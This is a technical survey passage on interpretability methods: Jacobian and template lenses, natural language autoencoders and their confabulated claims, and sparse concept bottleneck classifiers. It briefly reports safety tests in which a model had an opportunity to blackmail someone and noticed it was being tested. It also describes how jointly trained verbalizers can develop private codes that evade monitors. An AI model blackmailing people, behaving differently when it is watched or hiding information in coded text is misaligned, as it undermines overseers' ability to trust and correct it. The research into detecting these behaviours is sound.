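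Bhalla and colleagues chose SpLiCE's words with an L1 penalty instead of greedy pursuit, but both methods need a vector for every word. SpLiCE takes these vectors from CLIP itself. The middle layers of a language model have no ready-made word vectors, so researchers have to construct them before they can explain those layers in words.

### How the Jacobian lens obtains a vector for each token

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, constructs these vectors from the effect that an activation has on what the model says. The method is called the Jacobian lens (J-lens). If we change the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ slightly, the later layers pass the change on to the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. For small changes the relationship is approximately linear, and a matrix of derivatives,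 the Jacobian, describes it. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's output vector $w$ (ignoring a normalisation step). A small change $\delta$ at layer $\ell$ therefore changes the token's score by about $w \cdot J_\ell\,\delta$ on average. This equals $(J_\ell^{\top} w)\cdot\delta$, where $J_\ell^{\top} w$ is the token's J-lens vector. Of all small changes of a given size, one along the J-lens vector for "spider" does the most, on average, to make the model output "spider" at that point or later.

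Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how it uses the concept in that text. Averaging over many texts leaves mainly the general tendency. An older method, the logit lens, omits the matrix and compares middle-layer activations directly with the output vectors. It works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens was better at identifying the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, even when they averaged over only ten texts.

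The quickest way to read an activation is to rank all tokens by their dot product with it, but near-synonyms fill the top of the list, as "bird" and "gull" did above. Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit with non-negative weights to get a less repetitive list. This form of greedy pursuit needs less computation because it moves the weights a step towards the best fit after each new word instead of solving for it exactly.

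### Why the list usually stops at 25 tokens

Adding any vector, even a random one, improves the reconstruction of an activation a little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore decided how many tokens an activation uses by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than random directions did. This number was close to zero in the first third of the layers and had a median of about 25 in the middle layers, which is why they rarely set k higher. The 10% ceiling on explained variance applies to explanations of this length and excludes what the same number of random directions would explain.

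Twenty-five tokens usually represent far fewer than 25 ideas. After Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, had read only the word "shark", its highest-ranked tokens included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Gurnee and colleagues then gave it lists of 80 words and checked which of them ranked among the top 25 tokens. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. A reader may therefore learn no more from a long list of related tokens than from the name of the category.

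### Small components with large effects

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a list that explains so little variance is still important to the model. They recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activation just before it answered the request "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a word component, made of the 16 J-lens vectors that gradient pursuit selected, and a remainder. The word component contained a median of 6% to 7% of the variance.

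They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. If the model was about to say "soccer", they replaced the soccer component of its activations with the component for another sport. They counted the swap as a success if the new item was then among the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two items | 88% |
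| The 16-token word components | 59% |
| The other 93% or so of the concept vectors | 5% |

When they also prevented the last kind of swap from changing the relevant J-lens weights in later layers, its success rate fell from 5% to zero, so even those few successes had depended on the word component.

The comparison tests the direction of each change more than its natural size, because the researchers rescaled every change to the same size. A component with 6% or 7% of the variance is normally only about a quarter as long as the rest. The task also favours the J-lens, whose vectors are derived from their effect on the model's words, so we would expect them to influence which word it outputs.

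Prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step are a stronger test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to represent "spider" without outputting it. Swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such prompts, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for the intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a word component and a remainder, with k = 25. The word component typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, or 6% when the J-lens weights were held fixed.

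The method works better for some concepts than for others. In a related experiment, swapping one country for another gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words never did at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the word component, or the vectors for number tokens may not match the directions the model uses for those numbers.

### Abilities that survive without the word component

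Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens components at every token and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. They kept the components for the tokens the model was most likely to output next, to disturb its reasoning more than its choice of output. They ran light, medium and heavy versions of the test, which covered different ranges of layers.

| Effect of the removal | Tasks |
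|---|---|
| Almost none, even in the heavy version | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, locating an answer in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
| Performance well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions (TriviaQA), multi-step factual questions, translation, writing sonnets |
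| Much smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), tested with and without written reasoning |

Accuracy on the multi-step questions fell from near-perfect to close to zero after the heavy removal. The mathematics results fit the same pattern, since a model that writes down its intermediate steps has less need to hold them in its activations.

A word list is therefore a better guide to some behaviours than to others. In one test, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the word component. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width, but numbers appeared in the J-lens only when the researchers asked about the line's length.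 Someone relying on the word list would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't tracking the length.

These experiments used Anthropic's models, which outsiders cannot inspect. Gurnee and colleagues have released code and J-lens results for open models, so other groups can check whether the same pattern holds in those models.

### Words and phrases longer than one token

The J-lens has no vector for a concept that needs several tokens. In a safety test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the highest-ranked entries at one position were the fragments "black" and "ext". The ranked list also doesn't show how its entries are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a thought about how many legs a spider has, or from three separate thoughts.

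For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues propose the template lens. They had Claude write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, and averaged the model's activations at the end of each word's passages. If $\mu_w$ is this average for word $w$, $\mu$ the average over all words and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, the word's vector is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \epsilon I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

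where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The inverse covariance reduces the influence of directions in which the activations vary a great deal anyway. On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens found the hidden intermediate word much less often when it had several tokens, while the template lens did about equally well for words of one to four tokens. However, it requires a few hundred runs of the model per word, and it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers where the J-lens would show an intermediate step.

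The oracle lens produces phrases that nobody has listed in advance. One model proposes a set of phrases, and a second turns each phrase into a vector. In the blackmail test, its ten four-token phrases included "blackmail him by revealing". On average, the phrases explained 31% of the variance after a rescaling that gives all directions equal variance, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 10% for J-lens vectors. The gain requires a longer explanation and training two additional models.

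### Descriptions in free text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do not use a dictionary. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' design, a verbalizer writes a description of the activation, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description and converts its own activation at the last token into a reconstruction.

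If these copies were trained on reconstruction from the start, the verbalizer would produce nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation. The researchers therefore first train both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. At this stage the explained variance is about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write descriptions with low reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The finished NLAs explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

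This is far more than a J-lens list explains, but the two figures measure different things. A J-lens reconstruction is a weighted sum, so every part of it comes from a word on the list. An NLA's reconstructor is a language model and can infer things that the description leaves out. For example, if the description mentions "historical records of the Joseon dynasty", the reconstructor can add whatever usually accompanies such records. The NLA's explained variance therefore reflects the reconstructor's background knowledge as well as the description.

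Shorter descriptions give worse reconstructions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues condensed each description to two or three sentences, explained variance fell substantially, whereas paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points caused only small drops. The reconstructor had learned from longer texts, which may explain part of the loss. The test also compares only two lengths, so it doesn't show how many words a good reconstruction needs.

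*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a few well-chosen words can be enough to reconstruct much of an activation, even when they don't interpret it. The paper describes an NLA whose verbalizer received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens and whose reconstructor had to reconstruct the last of those activations. On average, its descriptions contained 11.2 consecutive tokens copied from the original text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an explained variance of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA, so a short quotation was enough to get most of the score. The paper does not treat this as a major problem at present, because the new NLA did as well as the ordinary one or better on most tests of what its descriptions reveal.

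### Good reconstruction with false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked NLA descriptions against the model's input text and found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. General themes were more reliable than details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description included the name of a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

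In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models with the same method and found that false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. Another language model, given only the NLAs' descriptions, answered questions about the original text with 79% to 86% accuracy and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the original text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions.

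That last range may overstate the problem, because a correct statement about the model's planned output could also lack support in the text so far. But many of the errors are clear. For a passage that gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description included "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These wrong names share letters with the real one, so they may still help the reconstructor.

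During training, the descriptions became more informative but also made more false claims. Lek and colleagues measured how informative they were using pairs of very similar texts that give different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". At the start of training, a text's own description made the right answer about two to three times as probable as the other text's description did. After a few hundred training steps, this ratio had risen to between three and eleven.

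Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstruction depends on individual claims. He changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured how much the reconstruction score fell. The original descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The 2% figure is a lower bound, since a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim test missed dependence at the same rate, the true figure would still be only 7% or 8%.

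Probes suggested that this was because the activation probably lacked many of the text's specific facts. They recovered the text's general meaning from the activation about three times as accurately as those facts. If the facts were missing, a longer description would add invented details rather than information.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows how weakly the reconstruction score responds to false claims in a description. The correct description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would win 50%. Changing one token turned the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true activation. If the change is at right angles to the existing error, the total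 error rises from 22 degrees to about 22.06.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together can develop a private code, in which a false statement reliably stands for something else. Dingeto found such codes in all five runs of a small experiment with artificial texts, where he knew exactly what each activation should contain. With a reconstructor that had not trained alongside the verbalizer, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their much larger NLAs, since paraphrasing barely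 affected reconstruction. But a paraphrase repeats a false claim in other words, so their test might miss a code of this kind.

NLA descriptions still bear some relation to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, such as "cheese" for "carrot". They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model wrote a line about a mouse or a house instead. Descriptions also helped explain why an early version of the model answered English messages in Russian. They repeatedly presented the user as a native Russian speaker, which gave the researchers something to check and led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer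 in the original language.

### Proposed remedies for false claims

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstruction score itself. The activation $H$ and the reconstruction $u$ both have length one, so the squared error is $2 - 2H\cdot u$. Suppose that a description fits several possible activations with average $\mu$. The best reconstruction points along $\mu$, and its expected error is

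$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

The expected error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. If the activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, the average is zero and the expected error is 2. When the activation points right or left, the description "horizontal" is correct and rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two still average to zero, so the expected error stays at 2. If the verbalizer instead guessed "right" or "left" and the reconstructor used that direction, the error would be 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which also averages 2. The score therefore doesn't reward a vague but correct description over a guess.

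Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and trains it to recover the original. If the noisy copy is equally close to "right" and "up", the description "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose "right", which lowers the error. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, limited the growth of false claims and produced fewer writing defects. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the method still rewards wording that helps predict the activation, whether or not the original text supports it.

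Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction. The reward rose, but an independent check of the claims showed no improvement. His other proposal, RECAP, changes the model under study. While the model trains, extra linear classifiers learn to predict chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the model to store those facts in a form that a probe can read. In the artificial texts, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts almost perfectly and developed no private codes. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, they stated only 44% to 46% of them correctly, compared with almost none without RECAP.

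The more practical benefit was that a separate probe could check the description. In Pythia-160M, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When Dingeto edited descriptions to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the AUC was still 0.95 with RECAP but fell to chance without it. However, developers have to choose the facts in advance and retrain the model, so RECAP cannot verify unexpected claims, which are a large part of the appeal of free text.

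Comparing descriptions from neighbouring tokens is an easier precaution. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recurred across the last ten tokens of a text were more likely to be true. They recommend reading NLAs for repeated themes and confirming important findings by other means. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that their oracle lens's descriptions contain fewer fabrications than an NLA's, because they freeze the part that turns phrases into vectors before training the phrase-writing model against it, but they have not tested this.

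### Word lists, learned features and free text in audits

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three kinds of explanation by having an AI agent judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 had been thinking in six conversations. The agent used the top 25 J-lens tokens, SAE features or NLA descriptions, and another model gave each answer up to ten points for correctness and evidence. The agent did modestly better with J-lens tokens than with SAE features on four claims and worse on one. It did about as well with J-lens tokens as with NLA descriptions in four of the six conversations.

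The NLA descriptions scored much higher in the other two conversations, with 10.0 against 4.5 and 9.9 against 6.0. The benchmark is biased towards them because its correct answers come from the earlier NLA study. In one of these conversations, though, independent evidence supports the NLA. Its descriptions presented the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka, when the J-lens showed nothing Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so it had probably detected something that was missing from the token list.

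SAE features can also represent things that words do not capture. In one set of SAEs, at most about 15% of the features corresponded to a few J-lens tokens, not counting features that only prompt the next word. Many of the others concerned details such as the variable in a programming loop or the first digit of a page range. Words can still help people name a feature correctly. One feature was active on technical and scientific passages, which suggested a name like "technical writing", but its J-lens tokens included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Suppressing it in the blackmail test reduced, from 28 to 10 out of 50, the number of runs in which the model remarked that the situation was a test.

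In any of these formats, the amount of reading depends on the number of explanations as well as their length. At 25 tokens per position, a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 25,000 tokens of explanation for a single layer. To detect whether a model suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the explanations at 50 random positions from its responses in each conversation. How much this misses depends on how often the signal appears. In a different collection of conversations, Gurnee and colleagues report that NLA descriptions indicated such a suspicion at 198 of roughly 94,000 positions, or 0.2%. Fifty random positions have a 92% chance of including a signal that appears at 5% of positions, but only about a 10% chance if it appears at 0.2%.

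## Classifying from a limited number of concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts from concept scores alone, so shortening the explanation can directly reduce the model's accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced the name, and one of its examples is a model that grades arthritis severity from concepts such as "bone spurs".

### From an image to a class

A CBM for images typically works in four steps.

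1. A trained network, the backbone, turns the image into an activation.
2. A concept layer turns the activation into one score per concept. It learns to do this from images with labels for the concepts they show.
3. The model standardises the scores, so that 0 is a concept's average over the training images and a negative score means that the concept is less evident than usual.
4. A linear layer multiplies each score by a weight for each class and adds up the results. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

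The table shows a toy classifier with three classes and six concepts, and its scores for one photograph.

| Concept | Score | Weight for gull | Weight for woodpecker | Weight for cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey back | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Chisel-shaped bill | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Striped wing | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Red crest | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cone-shaped bill | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

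The totals are −2.1 for gull, 8.3 for woodpecker and −3.6 for cardinal. Each total is a plain sum, so we can see that the chisel-shaped bill contributed 6 of the woodpecker's 8.3 points.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* compares three ways of training the two layers. In independent training, the linear layer learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores predicted by an already trained concept layer. In joint training, both layers learn together, and the researcher chooses how much weight to give concept errors relative to task errors. All three made about as many task errors as ordinary networks.

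Human concept labels are expensive, so later CBMs get their concepts and labels from other models:

- LF-CBM ("label-free") asks a language model for a list of concepts and uses CLIP to score them.
- VLG-CBM asks a language model for concepts that describe each class, and an object detector marks the images that show them.
- DN-CBM ("discover then name") trains an SAE on CLIP's activations, uses its features as the concepts and names each one after the nearest text vector.
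- M-CBM, by De Santis and colleagues, trains an SAE on the backbone's own activations. GPT-4.1 names each feature and labels about 1,000 images for it, and a new concept layer learns from those labels.

### One classifier for each sparsity level

To limit the number of concepts, researchers add a penalty on the linear layer's weights $W$ when they train it:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\;\; \text{average cross-entropy} \;+\; \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\|W\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|W\|_1\right]$$

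This combination is called the elastic net. The L1 part sets weights to exactly zero, and the squared part makes the result more stable when several concepts have similar scores. De Santis and colleagues set α to 0.99, so their penalty is almost entirely L1.

λ controls how many weights are nonzero. The simplest case has one numerical output, uncorrelated concepts, only an L1 penalty, and half the average squared error in place of the cross-entropy. Every weight then shrinks by λ, stopping at zero, just as an SAE's L1 penalty shrinks feature strengths. If the weights without a penalty are 3, 2, 1 and 0.4, they become 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 with λ = 0.5; 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 with λ = 1.5; and 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 with λ = 2.5. The three classifiers therefore use three concepts, two concepts and one. The series of classifiers produced by varying λ is the regularisation path, and plotting the accuracy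 of each against its number of concepts gives the trade-off curve.

The path may not include a λ that gives exactly five concepts per class, for researchers who want that number. *VLG-CBM* uses 50 values of λ, from one strong enough to give the sparsest layer down to 1/500 of that value. It then takes the classifier closest to the target and removes the smallest weights until it meets the target exactly.

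### Sparse decision layers without named concepts

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, had already applied this method to ordinary networks. They replaced only the final decision layer of each network with a sparse one. Its inputs were single entries of the activation, which they explained with the images or words that each entry responded to. They also wrote a solver that computes the whole regularization path for ImageNet within hours on one graphics processor.

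An accurate ImageNet classifier needed only about 20 of the 2,048 entries per class, and classifiers for toxic comments needed fewer than ten. For the rest of their tests, Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. The table compares its accuracy with that of the original layer, first with all the features each layer uses and then with only the *k* with the largest weights.

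| Task | *k* | Original layer, all features | Original layer, top *k* | Sparse layer, all its features | Sparse layer, top *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet, network trained to resist adversarial changes | 10 | 61.2% | 29.0% | 60.0% | 45.8% |
| Ten kinds of place | 10 | 83.3% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5 | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
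| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Insulting comments | 5 | 72.7% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.8% |

The sparse layer is about one or two percentage points less accurate than the original on most tasks and six points less accurate on places. It is more accurate on insults, perhaps because a layer with fewer weights is less likely to fit noise in the training data.

### Cutting a classifier down or fitting it at the smaller size

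In sentiment classification, accuracy depends heavily on how the classifier is limited to a few features. The original layer's accuracy drops to 53.1% with only its five strongest features, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the sparse layer keeps 90.4% with five. The original layer reached 91.3% without its strongest features, so they weren't necessary.

Redundant concepts can produce this result. Suppose a classifier has three concepts with nearly identical scores, "red crest", "red cap" and "red head", and outputs "cardinal" when their weighted sum exceeds 2. A dense layer may give each a weight of 1. If all three scores are 1, the sum is 3 and the classifier correctly outputs "cardinal". If we then cut the layer down to one concept, the sum falls to 1 and the classifier misses the cardinal. A layer fitted with one concept from the start gives that concept a weight of 3 and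 still outputs "cardinal".

*VLG-CBM* includes a similar test on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. The test keeps only the five largest weights for each species and counts how many predictions change. In three CBMs fitted without a limit, 49% (LF-CBM), 81% (LaBo) and 98% (LM4CV) of the predictions changed. In VLG-CBM, fitted with an average of five concepts per species, 0.12% changed, which is close to zero by design because there was little left to remove. The results for the other three models show the risk of displaying only the "top five reasons" of a dense classifier, which may not be enough to produce its decision.

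A single classifier can also learn to work with any number of concepts. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) train one using nested dropout. They arrange the concepts in a fixed order and, at each training step, keep the first *k*, with *k* drawn at random, and set the rest to zero. At test time, the classifier can add concepts one by one until it is confident enough. It needed two active concepts to reach 90% confidence on a picture of a gorilla and three on one of a boxer dog, but 14 to reach 95% on a difficult picture of a polar bear.

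Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict what a classifier would do. Crowdworkers saw visualisations of five randomly chosen features that the classifier used for one class, with their weights but without the class name. They then had to pick which of three images the classifier gave the highest probability of belonging to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original layer, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Both versions showed five features, so the difference more likely comes from which features the workers saw and how much of the decision those features explained than from the amount of reading. In the sentiment classifier, for example, one of the original layer's three strongest features for positive reviews responded to negative words.

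The sparse layers also made some faults easier to find. In a network that detects toxic comments, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the words displayed for its toxicity features. Other researchers had trained a second version to remove this known bias, but its sparse layer showed that it treated such words as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to one toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, which changed its classification to non-toxic.

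### Concepts per class and concepts per decision

The Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) counts the non-zero weights of each class and averages over the $C$ classes:

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{w_{k,r} \neq 0\}$$

In the toy classifier, gull has two non-zero weights, woodpecker four and cardinal three, so the NEC is 3. The NEC depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every photograph.

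The Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC) depends instead on each concept's contribution, the absolute value of its score times its weight. For the woodpecker photograph, the table shows how many concepts are needed to reach τ = 95% of each class's total contribution.

| Class | Contributions, largest first | Total | 95% of the total | Concepts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 2, 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.995 | 1 |
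| Woodpecker | 6, 2, 0.2, 0.1 | 8.3 | 7.885 | 2 |
| Cardinal | 2, 2, 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.18 | 3 |

The average for this photograph is 2, and the classifier's NCC is the mean of these averages over all images in the dataset. Classes that the model rejects count as much as the one it chooses, although De Santis and colleagues note that one could count only the chosen class. They prove that the NCC equals the NEC when τ = 100%, as long as no score is exactly zero. At τ = 95%, a given NCC is a slightly looser limit than the same NEC.

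Both measures treat the absence of a concept like its presence. The low score for "webbed feet" counts as one item in the table, which the reader sees as "not webbed feet". CBMs differ in how often they use absent concepts as reasons. In *VLG-CBM*'s bird experiments, these made up 23% of the top five reasons for LF-CBM and under 1% for VLG-CBM.

### Few concepts per class, many in the whole model

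Each class in the toy classifier uses at most four concepts, but the classes together use all six. The same happens in real models. The table shows how many different concepts M-CBM uses in total when it is limited to an average of five per class or per decision.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts available | In use at NEC 5 | In use at NCC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 278 | 253 | 271 |
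| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 7 | 73 | 29 | 47 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,648 | 2,343 | 2,572 |

An NEC of five gives the bird model 1,000 non-zero weights, so each concept in use is linked to about four species on average. The penalty doesn't encourage more sharing, because it is the same for a weight whether or not another class already uses that concept. A person can check a single decision by reading about five concepts, but would have to read more than 250 to check the whole model for errors.

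Limiting the total number of concepts requires a different method. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) use a mechanism that selects concepts for each input while keeping the set used across all classes small. They report higher accuracy than earlier CBMs with significantly fewer concepts.

Stammer and colleagues build the set one concept at a time, using greedy pursuit to choose from the features of an SAE. They fit the outputs of a "teacher", an unrestricted classifier on the same backbone, over a whole dataset instead of fitting a single activation. To speed up the search, they consider only features active in parts of the input that the teacher relies on and the concepts chosen so far don't cover.

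Across six image datasets, the method used 145 concepts on average and scored 0.4 percentage points below the teacher. Random selection used 231 concepts and scored 2.1 points below. For classifying news articles by topic, about 94 concepts gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear probe on more than 31,000 SAE features. Skin lesions were much harder to classify, and the classifier needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy. Because the method selects concepts that reproduce the teacher's outputs, it also reproduces any misleading shortcuts the teacher has learned. Stammer and colleagues argue that a short list of concepts at least makes these shortcuts easier for a person to find.

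### Accuracy at the same limit

De Santis and colleagues compared several CBMs at the same NCC. The table gives each model's accuracy at an NCC of five and, after the slash, its average accuracy over six NCC limits from five to 30. One row shows M-CBM with the stricter NEC limits instead.

| Classifier | CUB (birds) | ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no concepts | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
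| M-CBM | 73.7% / 74.2% | 72.8% / 75.5% | 72.2% / 73.6% |
| M-CBM, limited by NEC | 72.5% / 73.7% | 69.4% / 73.5% | 71.2% / 73.0% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% / 72.3% | 64.6% / 72.6% | too costly to run |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% / 71.1% | 61.4% / 67.6% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| DN-CBM | 48.1% / 66.2% | 43.9% / 56.1% | 60.2% / 70.0% |

The original network is the right comparison for every row except DN-CBM, which works only with CLIP and so starts from different activations. Some of DN-CBM's deficit may come from using CLIP rather than from the limit on concepts.

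With five concepts per decision, M-CBM loses three points on birds, four on ImageNet and almost seven on skin lesions. LF-CBM loses between 14 and 19 points under the same limit. The choice of concepts therefore matters at least as much as their number, and it matters more when the limit is tight. On birds, M-CBM leads LF-CBM by almost 16 points with five concepts per decision, but by only three on average across the six limits.

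M-CBM's results depend heavily on the model that names and labels the concepts. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, accuracy at an NCC of five fell by about two points on birds and five on skin lesions, and from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet. The open model gave many features the same generic name, and merging these left the ImageNet classifier with 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648.

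The unmodified VLG-CBM seems to do better than any CBM in the table. With an NEC of five, it reached 75.8% accuracy on birds, compared with 76.7% for its backbone. De Santis and colleagues left it out of the comparison because they found its accuracy did not depend on what the concepts meant.

### Information leakage

Concept scores can carry information beyond what the concepts' names describe, a problem known as information leakage. For example, a "striped wing" score might be 0.7 for most woodpeckers and 0.9 for most wrens. The linear layer can use this difference to tell the birds apart, although the explanation shows only that both have striped wings. In sequential and joint training, the linear layer can learn to use such differences because its training inputs are graded scores. In independent training, its inputs are yes-or-no labels, so it can't.

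With enough concepts, a classifier can perform well whatever the concepts are named. Suppose an activation has two entries, *a* and *b*, and we define a "pizza" score as *a* + *b* and a "violin" score as *a* − *b*. A classifier that needs *a* can add half of each score and recover it exactly. Its explanation would be "pizza and violin", but it would be as accurate as a classifier that used *a* directly.

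*VLG-CBM* proves a general version of this. Take a concept layer with $k$ random directions for activations of $d$ numbers, and any linear classifier with weights $w$ that works on the full activation. If we fit a new linear layer to the random scores, its expected squared error in imitating that classifier is at most

$$v_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ for } k \ge d$$

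where $v_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. M-CBM's ImageNet version has 2,648 concepts for activations of 2,048 numbers. Without a limit on its weights, its linear layer could in principle compute almost anything that the original decision layer could, whatever the concepts were called.

Limiting the number of concepts per class reduces leakage because the linear layer can no longer combine hundreds of scores to rebuild the activation. On ImageNet, a random concept layer averaged 62.0% accuracy over the six NEC limits but 41.5% at an NEC of five, compared with 73.2% for VLG-CBM. The limit helped much less on birds, where the random layer still reached 68.9% at an NEC of five, well above LF-CBM's 53.5% and the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. The backbone used for birds had already learned to separate the same species, so even random directions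 probably contained much information about them.

De Santis and colleagues ran a more direct test by replacing every bird concept with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza" and repeating the labelling and training. VLG-CBM matched the original network at an NCC of only about 1.5 with both real and random concepts. This happens because its detector, to save work, looks for a concept only in images of the class for which the language model suggested it. "Bird pizza" is therefore never labelled as present in other species, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species.

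The modified VLG-CBM in the table checks every image for every concept. Its accuracy fell with both real and random phrases, and real concepts were only slightly better at low NCC. M-CBM's real concepts clearly beat random phrases at an NCC of three to five, but from about ten upwards, real concepts and random phrases gave similar accuracy. M-CBM's 74.2% average on birds covers six NCC limits, and most of them are high enough for random phrases to do about as well. The result at an NCC of five is therefore better evidence that the named concepts are useful.

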